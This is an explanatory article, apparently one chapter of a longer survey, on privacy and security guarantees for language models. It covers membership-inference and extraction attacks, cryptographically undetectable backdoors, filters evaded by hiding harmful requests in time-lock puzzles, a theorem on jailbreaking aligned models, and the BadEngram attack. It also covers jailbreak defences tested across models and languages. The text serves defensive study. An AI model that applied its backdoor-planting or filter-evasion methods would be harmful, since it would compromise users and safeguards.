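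These figures come from *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022), which argues against calling such a model private. In its main example, a company fine-tunes the early language model GPT-2 on its users' messages with an ε of only 0.1. A user called Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company replies that its guarantee holds because the number came from the pre-training data, Peter having once posted it online with a document for the government. The company and its product are invented, but Peter W. is real and GPT-2 had memorised his number.

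One reply is that whoever published the number caused the leak. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini answer that a model can spread information much more widely, and compare this to someone who collects a person's scattered details and posts them in one place. Some people also never chose to publish their data. GPT-2's training text, for example, included a private group chat that someone else had put online. A second reply is that companies should explain to the public what the guarantee covers. The three researchers doubt this would work, since people already find differential privacy hard to understand even without two classes of data. They also worry that a leak like Peter's would make people distrust differential privacy even where it protects all the data, as in a census.

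Some researchers question whether the reported accuracy gains from public pre-training would carry over to sensitive tasks. Experiments often use ImageNet for pre-training and CIFAR-10 for private fine-tuning, although every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP reached 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without using any of its training images, which left little for private fine-tuning to add. The web may not contain similarly close matches for sensitive data such as medical scans.

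Thaker, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, tested this with one medical and two satellite datasets on which CLIP alone did badly. They kept the pre-trained model fixed and privately trained only a final layer. This beat private training from scratch on all three datasets, by as much as 67 percentage points, but the gain was at most about four points on the medical data, which are images of lymph nodes that may contain tumours. Public pre-training can therefore help with unfamiliar data, but the large gains came from satellite images, which are usually less private than medical records.

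The results also bear on a third objection, that the best private models are so large that users have to send their data to a company's servers. Training only a final layer takes much less computing power, so more organisations could do it themselves. This would not protect Peter W., because his number would still be in the base model. As a compromise, *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) uses a limited amount of public data and pre-trains privately on the rest. In an interview with AIhub, *Considerations for differentially private learning with large-scale public pretraining* (2024), Kamath suggests that developers stop sorting all data into just "public" and "private".

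Private fine-tuning is also better at teaching a model style than facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with six billion weights on about 20,000 encyclopedia articles, including some on AI products that did not exist when the model was first trained. Fine-tuning without privacy raised the share of supported claims in the model's articles about AI from 32.9% to 37.7%. With ε at 16 the share was 33.8%, and with ε at 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. In their tests, the privately trained models were often better at predicting the text but got more facts wrong, so a developer who checks only prediction error could miss the factual errors.

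In a separate experiment with invented facts, the small model GPT-2 learned none of them with ε at 13 or below, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. That experiment used only 30 facts, and private training works poorly on so little data, so these thresholds probably don't apply to large datasets. The insurer from earlier might still find private fine-tuning useful, because it wants an assistant that has learned how to answer letters without remembering what a particular customer wrote.

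### How membership tests went wrong

Almost no model in use has a privacy guarantee for its pre-training data, so researchers measure privacy by attacking the model. In a membership test, they score how well a method distinguishes texts in the training data (members) from other texts (non-members), usually using ROC-AUC.

In many tests, the non-members were newer than the training data, a flaw that Rando and colleagues describe. Suppose 60% of the non-members mention a recent date or event and none of the members do. A program that only looks for such mentions, without using the model at all, gets a ROC-AUC of 0.80. Several published attacks on language models had scored about 0.8 in tests of this kind. When other researchers chose members and non-members at random from the same source, such attacks often did barely better than guessing, according to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on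 Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025).

A difference in style or topic between the two groups of texts can cause the same mistake. Researchers can check for this by first testing whether a program that sees only the texts can separate the groups. If it can, a good score for an attack provides little information about the model.

The best remedy is a model whose training data is public. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on OLMo 2, a language model whose developers published its whole training process. They matched members and non-members on three characteristics and searched the training data to make sure the non-members weren't in it. They also made a mismatched version, which shows how much an attack's score depends on differences between the two groups. The benchmark covers later stages of training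 as well as pre-training, and they report that their findings also hold for OLMo 3 and other developers' models.

### What the best attacks achieve

Simple attacks may have failed in fair tests because they were too weak, or because a large model retains too little about each text for any attack to work. Hayes and colleagues tested these explanations with LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks. The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection of texts, so about half of the models are trained on any given text. To judge whether the target model was trained on that text, the attacker checks whether the target's error on it is closer to the errors of the reference models that were trained on it or of those that were not.

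This takes an enormous amount of compute. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to a billion weights, on up to 50 million texts each. They used 128 reference models for most attacks because doubling that number barely improved the attacks.

The attack's ROC-AUC was always below 0.7 against models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data and 20 tokens per weight. It was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights and was 0.553 for the largest model, but it did not fall steadily with size. The attack did better when models were trained on each text more than once. For a model with 44 million weights, two passes through half of the data, instead of one pass through all of it, raised the ROC-AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 with the same total amount of training.

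So membership inference can work on language models, but not well under these conditions. A real attacker would usually do worse than LiRA, because few attackers can train 128 copies of a model on similar data. The results may not hold for today's much larger models, or for fine-tuning, where a model often sees a small dataset several times.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA is much less precise when few of the candidate texts are members of the training data. Suppose an attack finds 10% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of the other texts. If half of the candidates are members, 91% of the texts it flags are members. If only 1% are members, the figure is 9%. The paper also finds that standard methods for reducing overfitting remove much of LiRA's advantage without making the model less accurate.

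VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 permits a ROC-AUC of up to 0.88, well above what LiRA achieved against the unprotected models. The proof therefore still allows as much leakage as Hayes and colleagues measured without any protection. Its advantage is that the limit holds for every sequence and every future attack, whereas a ROC-AUC of 0.6 is an average, and a few texts could be at much greater risk.

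### Extracting text

A model can resist membership tests and still repeat long passages from its training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well the membership attack worked on it. Ahmed and colleagues showed that attackers can recover most of a Harry Potter book from commercial products, probably because the web contains so many copies and quotations of it. A typical web page that a model is trained on once affects the model much less.

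Shorter pieces of text can do more harm. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini cite work showing that ChatGPT had memorised many people's phone numbers. They also mention a report that the coding assistant Copilot had memorised the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet after the owner accidentally published the key, and that another user withdrew money with it.

Developers can reduce memorisation without a formal guarantee. In Google's tests, each newer generation of ordinary Gemma models repeated less training text, which the VaultGemma team attribute to changes in the models' design and training. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe and still showed no memorisation. Its guarantee applies to individual sequences, so it would not prove that a much-quoted book, whose text may occur in thousands of sequences, is safe from extraction.

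### Testing a claimed epsilon

A privacy proof applies to a program only if the program does exactly what the proof assumes. The accounting for VaultGemma assumes that each sequence enters each batch independently at random. Google's team started with uniform batches, which are simpler, and had to change the method to get the best guarantee. A mistake in such a step could make the true ε larger than the claimed one without any visible sign.

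An audit can reveal this. The auditor writes some artificial records, called canaries, adds a random half of them to the training data, and then runs a membership attack on all of them. By the definition of differential privacy, the share of included canaries that the attack flags (TPR) can be at most e^ε times the share of excluded ones that it flags (FPR), plus δ. The true ε is therefore at least

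ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the auditor uses 1,000 canaries, and the attack flags 150 of the 500 that were included and 5 of the 500 that were excluded. The formula gives 3.4. Using a 95% limit on each rate to allow for chance, the result is still about 2.5, so a developer who claims an ε of 2 has almost certainly made a mistake.

Passing the audit doesn't confirm the claim, because the attack may have been too weak. The number of canaries also limits what an audit can detect. Even a perfect attack on these 1,000 canaries could not show an ε above about 5, so a developer who wrongly claimed an ε of 8 would always pass.

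Audits can also show which part of private training reduces leakage. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with clipping but no noise, and full DP-SGD on VaultGemma and three ordinary models with one or two billion weights. Clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee, but it may reduce memorisation, and without the clipping-only condition readers would attribute the whole effect to the noise.

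An audit with canaries has to begin before training. The insurer's software company could audit its own fine-tuning this way, but someone who downloads VaultGemma can't add canaries to a finished model. Google's memorisation test doesn't give a lower bound on ε either, so outsiders who rely on the figure of 2 have to trust that Google's code matches the published method.

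## Which guarantees are impossible, and what can replace them?

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can find every backdoor, and that no filter much weaker than the model it protects can block every harmful prompt for every possible model. The proofs concern the worst models an attacker could build, so ordinary backdoors and jailbreaks may still be easy to catch. But a user who downloads a model from a stranger needs evidence of where the file came from as well as inspection.

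### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly plans to tell applicants, for a fee, how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan.

Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature, a short code, for any message. Anyone with only the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce a valid one. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats part of each application as a message and some unimportant digits as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer.

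Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature. Any efficient program that found an input on which the original and altered classifiers give different outputs could also forge signatures, so if forgery is infeasible, finding the backdoor by testing is too. This protects the company against a black-box inspector. An inspector with the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

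Their second construction is undetectable even to a white-box inspector, who has the weights and the training data. The proof covers only two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. In one of them, the trainer draws random vectors gᵢ and random numbers bᵢ, which then stay fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The network classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

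A dishonest trainer runs this procedure on the right data, but chooses the vectors so that each gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus one half, where s is a secret vector. Adding s to any input then shifts the phase of every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore the classifier's answer. Anyone who doesn't know s would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers consider hard enough to base new encryption on to efficiently tell these vectors from ordinary random ones.

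In this version, the inspector can't detect the backdoor, but the company's secret gives it no real advantage over other attackers. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain s. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better.

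### How far the proofs reach

The white-box proof compares backdoored weights with clean ones, so it needs a precise description of the clean weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 networks have such a description because their hidden weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody has one for a trained network with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks and reports that defences that inspect the weights failed in its experiments. It does not have a full proof, and says the lack of such a description is the likely obstacle.

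*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) avoids the problem with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. The proof covers language models, but it assumes that honest developers scramble their models too. Developers don't do this, and the technique is still far too slow for practical use.

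Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the trainer of a deep network can choose its first-layer matrix together with a secret vector z, so that x and x + z produce almost the same output for any input x. The proof requires three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The later layers may stretch or shrink distances only by a limited factor, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. In a test with pictures of clothes, an altered picture of a boot produced an output much closer to the original picture's output than a picture of another boot did.

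Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the two kinds of matrix apart. Their distributions differ by about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, or roughly 1% if the layer compresses a million numbers into 100. Unlike in the 2022 construction, nobody without z can efficiently find pairs that are nearly as close. But language models don't start with such a fixed random layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to the models that most companies download.

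According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), an attacker who only poisons training data can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Suppose a training program turns 10,000 labelled examples into a model that recognises a secret trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program to learn the rule. If no efficient program can learn the rule, poisoning can't teach it to the model either.

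Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy case, the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. The attackers' models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' with 85% to 93%. In the hard case, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides' models had about 50% accuracy, which is chance.

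The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, but getting them is most of the problem in practice. Someone with thousands of such examples already knows that the model has a backdoor. In another experiment, an existing search method found good enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but mostly failed with ten. The method was also given the backdoor's output in advance. So although Kaneko's result shows that poisoning can't create a cryptographic barrier, a user may still be unable to find a trigger planted by poisoning.

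### Filters that are weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result about prompt filters that accept ordinary prompts, run much faster than the model they protect and have no access to its weights.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In a well-known example, the solution is the result of squaring a number many times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

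The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. To do this, the attacker takes a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing at random among plausible next words, and uses the puzzle's digits to make the choices instead. Because the digits look random, the prompt looks like any other. The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

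Ball and colleagues had to design a model that decodes and obeys such prompts. They admit that it is contrived, but argue that supposedly artificial flaws have mattered before. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts, programs that control digital money, by exploiting a weakness regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason not to ignore the theorem, though it is little evidence of how often real models will behave like the constructed one. In two further theorems, the model uses a secret or public key to cooperate with a malicious user, and every efficient filter fails, even one slower than the model.

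Output filters have a different limit. Ball and colleagues prove that an output filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, so a program that blocks passwords, or a system designed never to send customers' files to strangers, can still work.

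They conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe, but the theorems show only that no such filter works for every model and every kind of harm. In practice, putting a filter that uses little compute in front of a much more capable model is risky, because the model may decode a disguised request that the filter can't.

### Can a prompt bring back any behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that safety training can't prevent jailbreaks if it only makes a harmful behaviour rare. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a harmful component P₋, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved component P₊:

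P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

A prompt s changes the balance between them. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, the odds that the model continues like the harmful component become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

The attacker writes a prompt that the harmful component is likely to produce. If each sentence multiplies the odds of the harmful component by e^β on average, n sentences multiply them by about e^(βn), which eventually outweighs any positive α, however small. With α at one in a million and β at 1, 14 sentences make the harmful component more likely than not, and 19 raise its share above 99%. If safety training made the behaviour another thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only seven more sentences.

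A protective instruction at the start of the conversation also only lengthens the prompt needed to elicit the harmful behaviour. Generating several answers and choosing the best one doesn't guarantee safety either. Wolf and colleagues found early signs that training with human feedback makes the harmful component more distinct, which would raise β and shorten the prompt. The theorem doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely, so that α is zero.

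The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the harmful component stays distinct however long the text becomes. A model that reliably goes back to refusing after a few harmful sentences may have no such component. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so a company can still protect the model by limiting prompt length.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

All these theorems are about worst cases. A backdoor triggered by a simple phrase isn't hidden by cryptography, and practical scanners find many of this kind. A defender may also be able to neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

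The approach starts from an old method for correcting a faulty program's answers without knowing which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, as on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks P for x + u and y − u, and then asks P to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this 101 times with new random numbers and taking the most common result reduces the chance of an error to about 1%.

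The same idea works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple rule. If the rule is linear, for example, the answer for one input can be computed from the answers for several others. The defender chooses these other inputs so that each looks like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on average will get most of them right, even if its maker has planted a wrong answer for the original input.

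This is safer than adding a little noise to the input, the method behind the certificates for image classifiers. An attacker can corrupt all the answers near a chosen input, so the answers on the noisy copies will be wrong too. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) show that noise can neutralise a backdoor if the defender uses more of it than the backdoor's changes can withstand, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger change.

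The proofs for the new method cover only simple rules, such as linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees, and the defender must know in advance which kind of rule applies. Nobody has such a rule for replying to an insurer's letters, so the method can't yet clean a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques might work on real models.

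### What a signature proves

Where inspection fails, it can help to have provenance, which is evidence of where a model came from and how it was made. The table compares four kinds.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the model file | the holder of a certain key signed exactly this file | the model had a backdoor before the signing |
| Record of the training data | which data the developer claims to have used | the data contains poison, or the claim is false |
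| Proof of training | the stated data, program and random numbers produced these weights | the data contains poison |
| Test of derivation | two models are related | the model they both come from has a backdoor |

To sign a model, the publisher computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The user computes the fingerprint of the downloaded copy and uses the publisher's public key to check it against the signature. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. An attacker can sign a tampered copy with a different key, so the user must also confirm that the public key belongs to the publisher.

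*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how little of a model an attacker needs to change. Some new language models include a large table of stored values and a small set of weights that control how those values enter the calculation. The attack altered only these control weights in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They make up 0.019% of the model's 176 billion weights, which is still almost 33 million numbers.

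With the trigger, the altered model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of requests in one test and 64.0% in another. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and 0%. The altered model answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original. Checking the main network or the memory table would not have detected the attack, because it changed neither.

Fogel and colleagues also built a program that checks all the relevant files against a signed list of fingerprints before the model loads. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. They stress that it can't detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it.

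In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for companies that run open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they advise companies to establish a model's provenance before testing its behaviour, and to record a missing signature as an open risk. They explain that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

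The same article describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor in a smaller Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the model ran inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared, it leaked a project's credentials. A signature check would expose such a copy if someone passed it off as the original, but it would not help a user who knowingly downloads a stranger's modified version, since that file is supposed to differ from the original.

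When the software company fine-tunes the model, it changes the laboratory's weights, so the laboratory's signature no longer matches them. The company has to sign its own version, and the insurer then relies on both the laboratory and the company to be honest and competent.

Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend monitoring and other controls after deployment. On 1 December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training tools it developed with Microsoft and other partners to find and reduce risks in models (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, 2026). Its tests measure behaviour, so they complement a signature but can't replace it.

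### Records of data and proofs of training

A developer can publish a list of its training data, or only a fingerprint of the list, before training. The fingerprint prevents the developer from quietly changing the list later. If researchers discover a poisoned website, the developer can check which of its models were trained on it. Reese and colleagues recommend careful data sourcing and provenance checks as two of several layers of defence. But few developers publish such a list.

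A complete and honest list of the training data would still leave two problems. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and a user is unlikely to notice so few among millions. The list also doesn't cover the rest of the training. The trainer in Bogdanov and colleagues' construction uses exactly the same data as an honest trainer and tampers only with the random numbers for the first layer.

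A proof of training would show that a particular program, run on particular data, produced the published weights. Cryptographers have general methods for proving that a long calculation was done correctly, and checking such a proof takes much less work than doing the calculation. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues discussed using these methods for machine learning. A trainer who ran a different program or added secret data would almost certainly fail the check.

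The proof also has to cover the random numbers, because tampering with them is enough to plant their white-box backdoor. They suggest three solutions. The customer can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together so that the result is random as long as at least one is honest.

Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. This may be acceptable for a small classifier, but would be a heavy burden for the developer of a leading model. The method also suits only a customer who knows exactly which program and data to use and needs someone else's computers. The bank in the example wanted the company's expertise as well. If the company chooses the data and the program, the proof shows that it used them as specified, but not that it chose them honestly.

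### Tests of derivation

A company may want to know whether a model on offer is a fine-tuned copy of another, perhaps one with a known backdoor. If it has both sets of weights, it can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a copy stays much closer to the original than a model trained from a different random start. A seller can disguise a copy by reordering its neurons, so a good test has to compare features that reordering doesn't change.

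If the seller offers only an API, the company can compare the models' answers instead. Suppose unrelated models choose the same next word on 40% of 1,000 test prompts, while the suspect and its supposed parent do so on 70%. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. But the suspect's developer may have trained it on the parent's answers, or on very similar data. The test can therefore show that the models are related, but not that one contains the other's weights or which came first.

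A developer can prepare stronger evidence in advance. In Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, the developer can prove who trained the model by revealing the secret vector z. Anyone can then run the model on zero and on z and see that the outputs are almost identical. Nobody else could have found such a pair of inputs efficiently. The pair should still work after the later layers are fine-tuned, because the first layer already maps both inputs to nearly the same output, but a thief can destroy this evidence by replacing the first layer.

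Once the developer has revealed z, anyone can repeat the demonstration. They can also use z as a backdoor, so the developer would have good reason to keep it secret. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince others that the developer knows z without disclosing it.

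## Does a defence that works on one model work on another?

Most evidence that a defence works covers only one or two models. Developers can usually apply the same method to a new model, but its effect can change a great deal, and they generally have to rebuild trained parts such as detectors. Safety training is the least dependable defence, since a company can weaken it by fine-tuning the model on its own data, even if that data is harmless.

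Suppose the insurer's software company has protected its assistant and now switches to another laboratory's model. A defence can carry over in three ways, and it may work in one and fail in the others. The company can repeat a method, such as having the model paraphrase each customer's message before answering, or it may want to keep a part it has already trained, such as a filter for harmful answers. If the laboratory has made the new model hard to attack, the company also needs the model to stay that way after fine-tuning.

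### Repeating a method on a new model

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) attacked seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion weights and tried four simple defences on two of them. Paraphrasing the request reduced the attacks' success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Mistral 7B the rate rose from 50% to 60%.

Each of these figures comes from 20 prompts, run once. The rise on Mistral, from 10 successes to 12, could easily be chance, and the 5% on Llama is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%. The gap between the two models after paraphrasing, 12 successes against 1, is too large to be chance, but the judge may have caused some of it. The judge was a program that searched for stock refusal phrases, and it counted refusals written with curly apostrophes as successes. In the main experiment, at least 49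 of the 102 successes it recorded against Llama 3.1 8B were such refusals. The other 31 known cases all came from another Llama model, and none came from Mistral, so the 45% for Llama before the defence may be too high.

The choice of judge also changed which model looked weakest. By the program's count, Llama 3.1 8B was the most vulnerable of the seven, at 40.8%. When a language model judged the answers, Llama's figure fell to 18.4%, the second lowest, and Mistral was the most vulnerable at 62.0%. Nobody has properly checked the language model judge against human labels either.

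Better evidence comes from the tests by Nasr and colleagues, in which Spotlighting helped GPT-5 Mini against an adaptive attack but did almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein et al., 2026) reports similar differences when existing defences were applied to two models. With RMU, attacks transferred from other models succeeded 33.9% of the time on Mistral 7B, barely below the 36% without a defence, but only 1.0% of the time on Llama 3 8B. Circuit Breakers stopped nearly all the attacks on both models, but it turned 77% of Llama's answers to harmless prompts into gibberish, compared with 22% of Mistral's.

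### The same model in another language

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages. One defence they tested was a prompt that tells the model to check its own answer for harm. The table shows how often four of the models gave unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests under one jailbreak, with and without this prompt.

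| Model | English | Chinese | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% → 0.5% | 32.5% → 3% | 82% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% → 0% | 45% → 0% | 13% → 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% → 97.5% | 87.5% → 83.5% | 85.5% → 79% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% → 84.5% | 77% → 45.5% | 87.5% → 84% |

The prompt nearly doubled Llama 70B's rate of unsafe answers in English but reduced it by two fifths in Chinese. On a second set of 520 plain English requests, with no jailbreak, it raised Qwen 7B's unsafe answers from 3 to 48. Atil and colleagues suggest that the defence works better on stronger models because they follow instructions better. This fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude but doesn't explain why Llama 70B got worse in English and better in Chinese.

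The jailbreak transferred just as unevenly. Its prompt had been optimised for GPT-4o, yet in English it worked on only 15% of requests to that model, compared with at least 99% of requests to two Qwen models. It never worked on Claude in English, but an attacker could succeed by switching to Chinese. A developer who tests a defence only in English may therefore miss failures in other languages.

### Why attacks transfer

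Attacks may transfer between models because models trained on similar text develop similar internal structure, so an input that pushes one model towards compliance pushes others the same way. Earlier studies that Wertheizer and colleagues cite link transfer to overlapping training data and to patterns in the attack text. These explanations are compatible, since overlapping data could make the models' internal structure similar.

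To measure similarity, they gave pairs of models the same prompts. For each model they made a table K of how alike its activations were for every two prompts, and adjusted it so that its rows and columns averaged zero. They then compared the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ × ‖K₂‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator corrects for the tables' sizes. A score of 1 means the two models relate the prompts to one another in the same way, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. The models can have different numbers of neurons because the comparison is between prompts.

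Within a family of models, similarity correlated very strongly with attack transfer (rank correlation 0.91). Between families the correlation was −0.34, so attacks transferred slightly less well between the more similar models. Three other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. These correlations therefore give good support to the shared-structure explanation for closely related models, but none for unrelated ones. Wertheizer and colleagues nevertheless treat shared structure as the general cause of transfer and build their defence on it.

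The AnchorRep defence trains a small adapter on the model it protects. The main part of the training objective lowers the model's CKA with a second, unchanged model on harmful prompts, so that attacks developed on other models no longer transfer to it. Other parts push the model's activations on harmful prompts towards refusal and keep its behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original. Training uses only 30 harmful prompts and no examples of attacks.

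The team tested the defence on five models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion weights, against 2,000 attack prompts developed on 20 models. At most 1.1% of the transferred attacks succeeded on any protected model. But when the team removed the part that lowers CKA and kept the rest, the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral fell to 0%, though the model refused 32 percentage points more of the harmless requests that sound harmful. The team also reports that lowering CKA alone stops attacks but garbles ordinary answers. Since either part can stop the attacks, the defence's success doesn't show that the attacks transferred because of shared structure.

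Attackers who worked directly on the protected models did better. Attacks that alter a model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to its weights, still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. TAP, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 3, down from 50%. The developer also can't move a finished AnchorRep adapter to another model, and has to train a new adapter and choose a new weight for the CKA part each time.

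### Moving a filter

A filter that reads only text is the easiest trained part of a defence to move to another model, because it needs no access to the model's internals. Atil and colleagues trained filters on Qwen 7B's answers to plain harmful requests. On new answers from the same model, the best filter caught 92% of the bad ones, and 87% of the answers it flagged were bad. On other models' answers to plain requests, the best filter caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 55% of the answers it flagged were bad.

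Some of that drop may have occurred because most of the other models gave fewer unsafe answers than Qwen 7B. That alone would make a larger share of the filter's alarms false, even if the filter worked equally well on every model. Filters trained in the same way did well on all six models' answers to jailbreaks, where unsafe answers were much more common. Atil and colleagues don't separate this effect from a failure to transfer. The software company could keep such a filter when it changes models, but it would have to measure the false alarms again.

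### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

Three teams looked for something that many backdoors have in common, so that a defence built from known backdoors would also work on unknown ones. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders, programs that translate a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave a clean model and its backdoored copy the same prompts, each containing the trigger, and calculated how much each feature i changed on average:

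Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

In Qwen3 8B, different backdoors share some features, but no single feature controls them all. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three known backdoors. An unseen backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. Weakening one of the five features reduced that backdoor's success by 96%, but weakening any of the other four had almost no effect. When an attacker planted the same behaviour by editing the weights directly, weakening the most effective of the five reduced its success by only 42%.

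Mahmoud and colleagues tested backdoor detectors on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. Each model has its own list of features, so feature 3,459 in Qwen has no counterpart in Llama, and the team had to repeat the method for each new model. Within each model, a detector trained on one backdoor and tested across the whole set had a ROC-AUC between 0.60 and 0.81. The best single feature sometimes scored higher, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. In the Qwen family, the detector's score fell from 0.78 at 8 billion weights to 0.66 at 32 billion, but the feature lists also differed in length, so model size may not be the reason.

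Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, looked for common changes in the weights instead. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one on clean data and one with a backdoor, and subtracted the first set of weights from the second:

v = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

Averaging these differences over several attacks gives a "prototype". To clean a suspect model, the program picks the prototype most similar to the suspect's change from its base model. It then splits the change in each upper layer into independent components and shrinks those that line up with the prototype. Cleaning takes five to ten minutes per model once the prototypes exist.

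The team tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Prototypes built from text-classification tasks also worked on text generation, where they cut the success rates of three attacks from 59.5–100% to 6–9%. In the classification tests, one attack on Mistral still worked 33% of the time, so the abstract's figure of below 10% is too favourable. A prototype can be used on many suspect models with the same architecture, which makes it the most reusable part in this group, but a prototype for Llama does not work for Mistral.

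Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who strengthens the backdoor's components by 20% in advance, and the defence still reduced the backdoor's success rate to around 10%. Strengthening them by 50% ruined the model's ordinary accuracy. The attacker could instead try training the backdoor so that its weight changes point away from the prototype.

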